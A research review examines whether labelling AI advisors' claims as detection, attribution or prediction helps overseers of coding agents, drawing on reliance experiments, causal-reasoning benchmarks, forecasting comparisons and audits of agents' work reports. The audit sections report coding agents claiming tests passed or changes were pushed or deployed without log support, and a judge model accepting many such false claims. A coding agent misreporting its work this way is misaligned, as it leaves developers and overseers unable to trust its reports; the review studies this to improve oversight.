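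Students who received no feedback had some idea that the advisor was unreliable. In the second experiment, they rated how often the advisor was wrong on a seven-point scale, giving 4.0 to one that had always been wrong and 3.0 to one that had always been right, but they followed both equally often. Even with feedback, students couldn't tell whether a bad advisor was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely.

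The students held short conversations with a model set up to persuade them, which is not how most AI advisors work. The finding about feedback still matters for the three kinds of claim, because a supervisor who checks the advisor's counts and forecasts will build a record of its accuracy on detection and prediction, but not on attribution unless the company also runs randomised tests.

The record on forecasts could even mislead the supervisor. Among confident students whose advisor had been right four times, 67% of those who knew this gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't know. A supervisor who has seen the forecast of 85 come true may likewise accept the advisor's false claim about the reward setting. A claim-type label might prevent this by reminding the supervisor that accurate forecasts don't show how often the advisor is right about causes. The label might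 also have no effect, because it would not provide that information.

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students in the third experiment, while a bare hint such as "The correct answer is A" persuaded 17%. With feedback, students also learned whether to trust hints, following them in 25% of cases if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier ones had been wrong. A short labelled note may therefore be safer than a chat in which the advisor can argue for its explanation. In a fourth experiment, AI advisors persuaded people more often than human advisors (83% versus 65%).

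### When a forecast changes the choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on predictions. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, or nothing if it had predicted that the person would take both. The contents were already fixed when the person chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

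In the first of four studies, with 200 people, 41% gave up a sure dollar by taking only Box B when they believed an AI system had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% did so for the AI system and 15% for a random process. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although no AI system had predicted anything. People who saw no evidence of the system's accuracy guessed that it was right about 62% of the time.

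Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the results. When the system always predicted that they would take both boxes, 31% still took only Box B in the last round, about twice the share who did so with a random process in the second study. The system's overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds because people changed their behaviour to fit its predictions, which stayed the same.

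The forecasts were about the players' own choices, so the game is a poor model for a forecast of April's skip rate and a better one for a forecast that the supervisor will approve the next release. There was also no detection or attribution claim to compare with the forecast. The effect was not specific to AI. In the third study, which used invented situations such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI system's. The risk for overseers is that a forecast can influence the events people later use to judge it.

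### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

Claim-type labels would add to the marks that developers already put on AI advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful, using 400 online workers and the AI model GPT-4o. Each worker answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered once alone and again after reading advice, which was randomly good or bad. One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

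To judge reliance, Bo and colleagues used only the cases where the worker's first answer differed from the advice. They then calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share who follow good advice / share who follow bad advice

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
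|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three additions made people follow bad advice less. Highlighting and unstated answers also seemed to make people follow good advice less, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04). But for the jars, none of the additions improved the ratio under any of three definitions of following advice. In total, Bo and colleagues compared the ratio 12 times and found one significant improvement, which could easily be due to chance.

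The workers also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they decided correctly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes mixed results in other research too, where some ways of showing a model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others don't.

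Showing people the evidence may be more useful than any of these marks. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, along with its certainty and two documents it had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. The workers decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong and whatever its certainty. Those who trusted the system less used the documents more, and those who trusted it more used the explanations more.

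The documents were one click away in the same window. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. An AI advisor could put a sample of the logs beside its count of skipped tests. For the claim about the reward setting, it could show a comparison of both settings on the same tasks. If there is no such comparison, a blank space in its place might be more informative than the word "Attribution".

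### Do people ignore labels?

One objection to claim-type labels is that people will ignore them. The best-known evidence concerns labels about who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 2.0.

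People had noticed the label, since 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. They may have had no reason to change their minds, because a good argument for paying athletes is no worse if an AI model wrote it. The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI.

Other experiments show that labels can change attitudes. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the reasoning in online comments. Their average trust rating for the commenter was 3.69 when the comment was labelled as human-written, 2.93 when it was labelled as AI-written and 2.83 when it had no label. But attitudes don't always affect decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much.

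Claim-type labels may do better than authorship labels because they vary from sentence to sentence. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help. In one study they review, medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT as readily with a warning that it can make mistakes as without one. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail worked better, improving appropriate reliance on three different tasks. A claim-type label would be more like those descriptions if supervisors also knew that the advisor is often wrong about causes. Otherwise, they would have to work out for themselves why an "Attribution" label calls for more care.

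Labels could also lose their effect over time. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder, just as they ignore alarms that sound too often. Their experiment took about ten minutes, so it couldn't test this. If an advisor labels nearly every sentence "Detection", a supervisor who reads its notes daily may stop noticing the labels and miss the rare "Attribution".

### Could a label earn unearned trust?

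A more worrying objection is that people will trust a claim more because it has an official-looking label such as "Detection".

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of each car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the advice more, but people who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

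If people treat labels the same way, "Detection" would make them less careful and "Attribution" would not make them more careful. The comparison is imperfect. Agreement between two sources is usually a good sign, and people may have relied on it out of habit in an experiment designed to make it misleading, whereas a label naming the kind of claim doesn't suggest independent confirmation. Still, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar result for citations, which can increase trust even when they give weak support.

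*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) is more hopeful about labels for AI agents and proposes marking each statement by the kind of knowledge behind it, using terms from Indian philosophy. A medical agent would mark "your blood pressure is 120/80" as perceived and "this suggests you are at low cardiovascular risk" as inferred, so that the patient could give each the right weight. The proposal assumes that people will treat the inferred statement with more care and won't trust the measurement too much. The car experiment casts doubt on both assumptions. If the blood-pressure cuff was the wrong size, the reading is wrong, and the label "perceived" may discourage the patient from asking about the cuff.

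This objection has better support than the other. Readers who trust a wrong claim because of its label are worse off than they would have been without the label, whereas those who ignore a label lose little more than the time and space it takes up.

### The missing experiment

To test how labels affect overseers, researchers could invent a coding agent and simulate its logs, so that they would know for certain whether a reward setting caused a rise in skipped tests. People with experience of supervising software would read notes from one AI advisor, each containing a single claim. The kind of claim would vary between notes, while length, stated confidence and style stayed the same. As in Bo and colleagues' experiment, each person would give an opinion before seeing the claim, then choose to act on it, reject it or pay for a check.

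The researchers would randomly assign people to see claim-type labels, no labels or a meaningless mark of the same size, such as a reference number. The mark is necessary because any addition might make people slow down. Some notes should make the kind of claim clear, and others should use ambiguous phrases like "is linked to". Labels could help most with the ambiguous notes, since many readers take such phrases as causal.

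In one version, the advisor would be right equally often on all three kinds of claim, say 75% of the time. If people without labels still followed detection claims more than attribution claims, they would be responding to the kind of claim itself. This version would also show whether labels create such a difference even when accuracy is equal. A second version, with unequal accuracy, would be needed to test whether labels help people adjust to an advisor that is better at some kinds of claim than others.

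Suppose that acting on a true claim earns 1 point, acting on a false one loses 1 point, and a check that always reveals the truth costs 0.2 points. For a claim with probability p of being true, the expected scores are

act at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
check first, then act only if true: p − 0.2

Accepting a claim without checking it is better only when p, the probability that the claim is right, is above 0.8. Suppose the advisor is right on 95% of detection claims, 50% of attribution claims and 80% of predictions. The best policy is then to accept detection claims and check attribution claims, while either choice scores the same for predictions. With equal numbers of each kind, this policy averages 0.60 points per claim, compared with 0.55 for checking everything and 0.50 for accepting everything. Even perfect use of the labels would bring only a modest gain in this case. The gain would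 be larger if the advisor's accuracy varied more between kinds, and would disappear if it didn't vary.

A third version would mislabel some attribution claims as "Detection". If correct labels made people 10 percentage points less likely to follow false causal claims, and wrong labels made them 20 points more likely to, labelling would do more harm than good once more than a third of the labels on such claims were wrong.

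Experiments should mainly measure what people do. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI advisor and ranked them again. When the advisor fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the proportion of people who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, but their trust in the advisor did not detectably change. Researchers could still ask about trust after each decision, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does to test whether high trust precedes accepting bad advice. They would also need to vary the feedback people receive. In the most realistic arrangement, people would learn whether the advisor's counts and forecasts were right, but not whether its claims about causes were.

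Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose labels widen the gap in reliance between detection and attribution claims by 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding this effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 780 independent decisions in each of four conditions (detection and attribution claims, each with and without labels), or more than 3,000 in all. Bo and colleagues had about 200 decisions per group on each task. Each person could make many decisions, but the total would then have to be higher, because decisions by the same person resemble one another.

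There would be a good case for labels if they led people to act on fewer false attribution claims without rejecting more true ones, if they did this better than the meaningless mark, and if the effect lasted for weeks of daily use. If people relied less on true and false claims alike, that would show only that labels make people warier, which a general warning might do just as well. If the "Detection" label made people more likely to accept false counts, that would be a reason to drop it, and perhaps to mark only the claims that need checking.

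## How well AI systems keep the three kinds apart now

The value of claim-type labels depends partly on how much an AI advisor's accuracy differs between detection, attribution and prediction. No known study has measured all three for one AI system on the same data, or asked a system to label its claims by kind and then checked the labels. Researchers have tested the abilities separately, on different models and subjects. Two audits from autumn 2026 compare coding agents' reports of real work with their logs.

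Many of the tests used models from 2024 or 2025, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Their results are a good guide to the mistakes an advisor can make, but not to how often it would make them today.

### Detection: going beyond the data

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in all. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it left out whom or how many the finding applied to, stated the finding in the present tense, or recommended action. An AI advisor would generalise in this sense if it turned "the agent skipped a test in 7% of the 1,000 runs after 3 March" into "the agent skips tests", which drops the rate, the sample and the date.

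The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them.

| Source of the text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
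| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the original abstracts, while the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. This is good evidence of restraint in Claude 2, which generalised in 19% of its summaries of the same medical abstracts. The evidence is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064), because it generalised almost exactly as often as ChatGPT-4.5, whose result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

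Telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

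People can summarise research without overgeneralising. Experts who summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, their odds of generalising were nearly five times the experts' odds.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim, so a generalised conclusion may still be true. The models rarely turned a finding into a recommendation, which is the change that matters most for claim types. Given a plain request, each of four older models did so in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries, and made the reverse change in 4 to 10.

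Some of the changes of tense also changed the kind of claim, which is a more serious error. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote in its summary that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a move from past to present tense, but it also turns a detection claim into an attribution claim. They did not count such cases separately, so their study provides no rate for the error that claim-type labels are mainly meant to prevent.

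An advisor can also go beyond the data by reporting a state the data do not record. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (November 2026) tested how well ten locally run models could estimate the questionnaire answers of 80 adolescents from about 2.4 million of their Instagram messages. The models did better on experiences that leave visible traces, such as discrimination or bad treatment by peers, than on the adolescents' own sense of their lives. They often took supportive messages as evidence that someone felt supported, even when that person had reported otherwise.

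According to the same study, a model can have a small average error and still miss unusual cases. If most adolescents score near 3 on a five-point scale of support, a model that predicts 3 for everyone will usually be close, but it can't identify the few who feel alone. Similarly, an advisor that always rated coding agents' tendency to hide failures as "low" could look accurate until it assessed an agent that does hide them.

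Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

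These are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it answered about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and admitted not knowing about 8, while a rate of 4% means it gave about one wrong answer. The test covers remembered facts, so a model that readily admits to not knowing a date might still invent a reason for a rise in skipped tests.

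### Attribution: finding a cause

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists "inaccurate representation of causal relations" separately from invented facts, wrong chronology and unjustified generalisation. It draws on journalists' evaluations of more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 2025. In one, ChatGPT blamed a stock market crash in April on an escalation of US tariffs. The evaluator, from Radio-Canada, said the cause was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, not the dispute between the United States and its neighbours. The crash and the dispute both happened, as did the rise in skipped tests and the new reward setting. Evaluators found a significant problem in 45% of answers, but the toolkit doesn't give a separate figure for causal errors.

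To score causal claims in large numbers, researchers need data whose causes they already know, so they usually simulate it. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 75 such datasets around common statistical traps. In one trap, Simpson's paradox, a drug seems to help patients overall, but separate analyses of young and old patients show that it harms both groups. In the easiest version of the question, the researchers name age as the confounder and tell the model to adjust for it, while in the hardest they ask only whether the drug affects recovery.

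The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the available marks when it could write and run code. Its score fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest with code, and from 61% to 18% without it. A supervisor who asks "Why did skipped tests rise?" gives no hint about task difficulty, so the scores on the hardest questions are the relevant ones. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. On a sample of 150 answers, its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum, which is too little to change these findings.

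Du and colleagues also showed three models data about a drink under two invented brand names, HealthPlus and UltraSugar. Under each name, the data showed a benefit in one case and harm in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

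Du and colleagues tested whether models could tell if Dutch research funding data showed a bias against women. Every model attributed the figures to either gender or Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis found no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline and no paradox. The models had explained differences that could easily be due to chance, so they erred first in detection and then in attribution.

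### Familiar stories

The brand-name example suggests that models sometimes name a cause because it sounds right. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested this by replacing words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in causal questions with X₁ and X₂. The numbers and the causal structure stayed the same, so a model that relies on them should give the same answers.

Five small models answered 61.8% of questions about interventions correctly with the original words and 54.2% with placeholders. The drop was 21 points for questions about vaccines, a topic on which models can draw on a lot of text about cause and effect. On questions about plain association, accuracy hardly changed (50.8% and 51.2%), but guessing on these yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so accuracy had almost no room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence for Yu and Zhou's conclusion that placeholders do not simply make every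 question harder.

Nine larger models, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families, lost an average of 6.7 points on the questions about interventions. They had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is not how anyone would use a leading model to investigate a fault. The June 2026 result is therefore better evidence about models' first guesses than about their considered answers. First guesses still matter for an advisor that writes short notes. It might give a familiar explanation, such as "Rewarding speed made the agent cut corners", before looking at the tasks.

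In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested the causal judgments of 12 open models when given no data. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The researchers gave each model pairs of variables from six published causal diagrams and asked whether one directly causes the other. In a simple diagram, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. Exposure is then an indirect cause of the positive test, and a claim that the test causes the infection reverses the direction.

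The models wrongly labeled 40.0% of indirect relations and 36.0% of reversed ones as direct causes. They made the same error on 28.2% of other pairs with no direct link, so much of the problem is a general tendency to overreport direct causes. On one large medical diagram, even the bigger models named direct causes that were in the diagram less than one time in ten.

Calling an indirect cause direct may do little harm, since preventing exposure does prevent positive tests. Reversing cause and effect is worse because it can lead a supervisor to fix the wrong problem. For example, an advisor might report that skipped tests caused a backlog when the backlog led the agent to skip tests. Stated confidence would not have helped identify these errors, because the models gave at least 80% confidence for 85% of their errors on reversed relations and 81% of those on indirect ones. Agreement between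 different models, or between differently worded questions, was a somewhat better indicator of accuracy than stated confidence, but the improvement could be due to chance.

### Agents that run their own experiments

A modern advisor can run experiments and analyse the results as well as answer from memory. In autumn 2026, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this ability in *ACED*, using simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent could run 15 experiments before recommending a fix and explaining the cause. They assigned each control's causal role at random, so familiar explanations didn't help.

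A fix passed if it recovered at least 90% of the benefit of the best one. The explanation had to identify the signal that marked the hidden cause, the signals that merely moved with the output, and the direction in which each useful control worked. These are results from each model's first run on 54 systems:

| Model | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause correctly |
|---|---|---|
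| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 13% |
| Average of all 12 models | 20% | 11% |

Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded 43% of the time on average, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Results varied a good deal between runs.

Only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. The standard was strict, because an agent could fail by leaving a few misleading signals off its list, and a supervisor might not care about those. But a good fix doesn't require a good explanation. A simple script that ranked the controls by how closely they moved with the output, then tried them in turn, repaired about half of the systems. That was nearly as many as the best agent repaired, though the script could not explain the cause well. So if the skip rate falls after a supervisor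 follows an advisor's recommendation, the supervisor has better evidence for the remedy than for the advisor's account of why it worked.

The agents did far better when someone had already chosen the question. Chen and colleagues also asked 17 models questions such as whether a named factor affects a named outcome, and let them request data and run experiments. With the best setup for each, nine models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully solved fewer than 4% of the failing systems. An advisor may therefore answer "Does the reward setting affect skipping on the same tasks?" much more reliably than "Why did skipping rise?"

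No model repaired more than 6% of the faults that had two independent causes. An advisor that identified the harder tasks as a cause might stop there and miss a reward setting that also contributed. Some of the difficulty came from the test's rules, which required agents to rely on their own notes from one step to the next. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history of the investigation, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%.

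### Prediction: level with professionals

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

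The headline result is for the ten best of 274 bots, but a company usually has only one advisor. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The AI advisor in the example could therefore be a much worse forecaster than the headline result suggests.

A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came out in July 2026. It concluded that AI models had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records, but its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that a new round of human forecasts would only postpone the same problem. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but Wilson's comparison is still the stronger evidence because both teams forecast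 in the same season.

### Why a good forecaster may not know the cause

In the example, the April forecast came true although the stated cause was false, and a longer record of good forecasts would not have revealed the error. Suppose two advisors both forecast 85 skips per 1,000 runs, but one attributes the skips to the new reward setting and the other to harder tasks. If they made identical forecasts for a hundred months, their scores would be tied even though at least one of them was wrong about the cause.

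To tell the two advisors apart, the supervisor has to ask what the rate would be under the old setting with April's mix of tasks. The advisor that attributes the whole 3-point rise to the setting would forecast 55 per 1,000, and the one that attributes it to the tasks would forecast 85. A randomised test would show which forecast is closer. A forecasting record is therefore evidence of causal skill only if it includes forecasts of this kind, checked against a comparison group.

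Forecasters can even do well by copying a market price. Some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the event, so the price reflects what many others expect. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A program that repeated the price would have matched or beaten nearly all of them, without any information about why the event might happen.

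The near-tie with professionals and GPT-6 Astra's 43% on failing systems don't show that AI predicts better than it explains. The two results came from different systems, and nobody knows how professional investigators would have scored on the repairs.

### Labelling the strength of evidence

*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, June 2026) is the closest test of whether AI systems can apply labels like these, though its labels describe the strength of evidence instead of the kind of claim. The test used 16 small collections of AI research papers and 96 conclusions that someone might draw from them. Human annotators had graded the support for 61 of these conclusions as moderate and for 35 as weak. The CalBrief system had a language model identify each paper's role and the gaps in the evidence, then applied a fixed rule to choose between "moderate", "weak", "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence".

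CalBrief's grades matched the annotators' on 3 of the 96 conclusions. Grading every conclusion "moderate" would have matched on 61, and the model Kimi-K2.6, without a rule, matched on 66. CalBrief's rule returned "uncertain" whenever it found a relevant gap, such as the lack of a test outside the original benchmark. The annotators' guidelines more sensibly allowed "moderate" for a conclusion that claimed no more than the papers had measured.

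Much of the failure came from the scoring, though. The annotators had used only two grades, so "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" could never count as correct. Fu and colleagues investigated this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the annotators' two grades equally. Offering the models four grades instead of two accounted for about 63% of the difference in score between direct questions and CalBrief. Telling them about gaps in the evidence accounted for about 1%, and the rest of CalBrief's procedure for 36%.

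Fu and colleagues then merged the extra grades into the original two. When they counted "uncertain" as "moderate", CalBrief's score rose from 0.04 to 0.53, above the 0.39 it would get by grading everything "moderate". When they counted both extra grades as "weak", Claude Sonnet scored 0.65 at best, compared with 0.56 when it had only two grades to choose from. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did slightly worse than with two grades. The extra grades were therefore somewhat informative, at least for one model.

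An advisor that wrote "uncertain" beside nearly everything would still give a supervisor little help. If developers added an "unestablished" label to the three kinds of claim, an advisor might overuse it in the same way. The result is less informative about detection, attribution and prediction themselves, because a model could recognise every causal claim and still misjudge how well the evidence supports each one.

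### "I ran this" and "this now works"

Coding agents usually write a short report for the developer after finishing a job. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish two types of claim in these reports. An action claim states what the agent did, as in "I ran the tests". An outcome claim states what the work achieved, as in "the bug is fixed".

The agent's log records every command, so a developer can check a detection claim about what the agent did by searching the log. Verifying a claim about the outcome takes a further step, which depends on the kind of claim. "All tests pass" is also a detection claim, and verifying it requires a test run on the final version of the code. "My change stopped the crashes" is an attribution claim, which has to be tested by running the program with and without the change. "The server will start normally" is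 a prediction. An agent that reports "this now works" can suggest all three without having evidence for any of them.

In September 2026 Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published a comparison of agents' plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 real work sessions, 83% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Reports referred to about 9% of the actions on average. A short report has to leave most actions out, so that figure alone doesn't indicate a problem. About 63% of claims described actions, 32% described outcomes, and 5% described things the agent had not done.

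In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. So action claims can be false too, though they are easier to catch.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no support in the log for 63 of them. This is not the general rate, because they sampled from claims that simple text matching had failed to settle and spread the sample across the different verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that judged the claims. The model agreed with the human check only 56% of the time and accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims. An AI advisor that reviews a coding agent's work could be similarly lenient, and would then pass the agent's false claims to the supervisor as its own.

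The comparison with plans also showed that the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Agents may be turning statements about the future, such as "I'll run the tests", into reports such as "I ran the tests" without having run them. The measure compares only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show how often this happens to a particular claim.

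In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 of these contained two or more such claims. Because both audits used the same collection, they don't provide independent evidence about other agents or other kinds of work.

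To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted into categories 339 claims that the agent admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Problem | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69% |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13% |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8% |

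The overstated successes include 56 claims (17% of the 339) in which the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. One agent rebuilt a plug-in and ran a start-up test using a stand-in for its host program. The test passed, but instead of reporting just that result, the agent said the plug-in "should start normally". The user tried it at once, and it hung.

An AI system's evidence can also come from the wrong version of the software. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A real health check had passed, but it had tested the old version, and the new one had not started. A citation to that check would have looked convincing.

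Nobody has measured how often outcome claims in general lack a verifying step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that the step was often missing in the cases they checked by hand, but give no rate. Yang and colleagues' 17% is a share of admitted errors, not of all outcome claims. To measure the overall rate, researchers would have to sample outcome claims at random, decide what check each one needed, and look for that check in the log. Some newer tools would make this easier by linking each claim in a report to the command that supports it.

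Unsupported causes made up 25 of the 339 claims (7%). In one case, an audio program played no sound. An assessment the agent had requested suggested that one component might not be receiving the audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component produced a silent stream, although the agent had not isolated it as the cause. The agent wrote a replacement that compiled successfully, but this did not show that the original component was at fault.

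Such claims probably make up more than 7% of unfaithful ones. Yang and colleagues started from errors that users had noticed, and users notice a hanging plug-in or a missing file much more easily than a plausible explanation that is wrong.

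## Designing the labels and training a model to use them

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. Under these rules, models should be open about uncertainty and not mislead people, but neither company has a known rule that models should mark a claim as detection, attribution or prediction.

### What developers ask of models now

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules, on 29 October 2026 and grouped them under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and judged the two "philosophically and practically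 similar". A rule on claim types would have stood out as an addition, so the new edition probably doesn't contain one.

An earlier edition, which OpenAI (2025) published in October, came close in one place, where it listed reasons a model might be uncertain. These included "predictions of future states" and questions that the world itself can't settle, such as historical counterfactuals. Attribution claims depend on counterfactuals, so the list touched on both prediction and attribution, but only as reasons to hedge. The model was supposed to hedge in ordinary language, such as "I think", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. An advisor following this rule could write "I think the new setting caused the rise" and "I think the rate will reach 85", hedging both claims the same way even though they need different checks.

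Some of the worked examples in that edition did separate a pattern from its cause. When a user asks for average US college-entrance scores by ethnicity, the approved answer gives the figures and adds that many underlying factors, including socioeconomic status, influence the differences. That caveat is itself a vague causal claim. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation, and the approved answer lists the condition as one typical cause among many. That example was meant to leave diagnosis to doctors, but a model could also learn from it to be careful about causes.

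The October 2025 edition also treated withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. An advisor would arguably break this rule if it wrote only that the new reward setting "caused" the rise, knowing that nobody had compared the two settings. But a company building a product on the model could override the rule with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the approved reply deflects them. An overseer who depends on honest labels would therefore need to know whose instructions the advisor follows.

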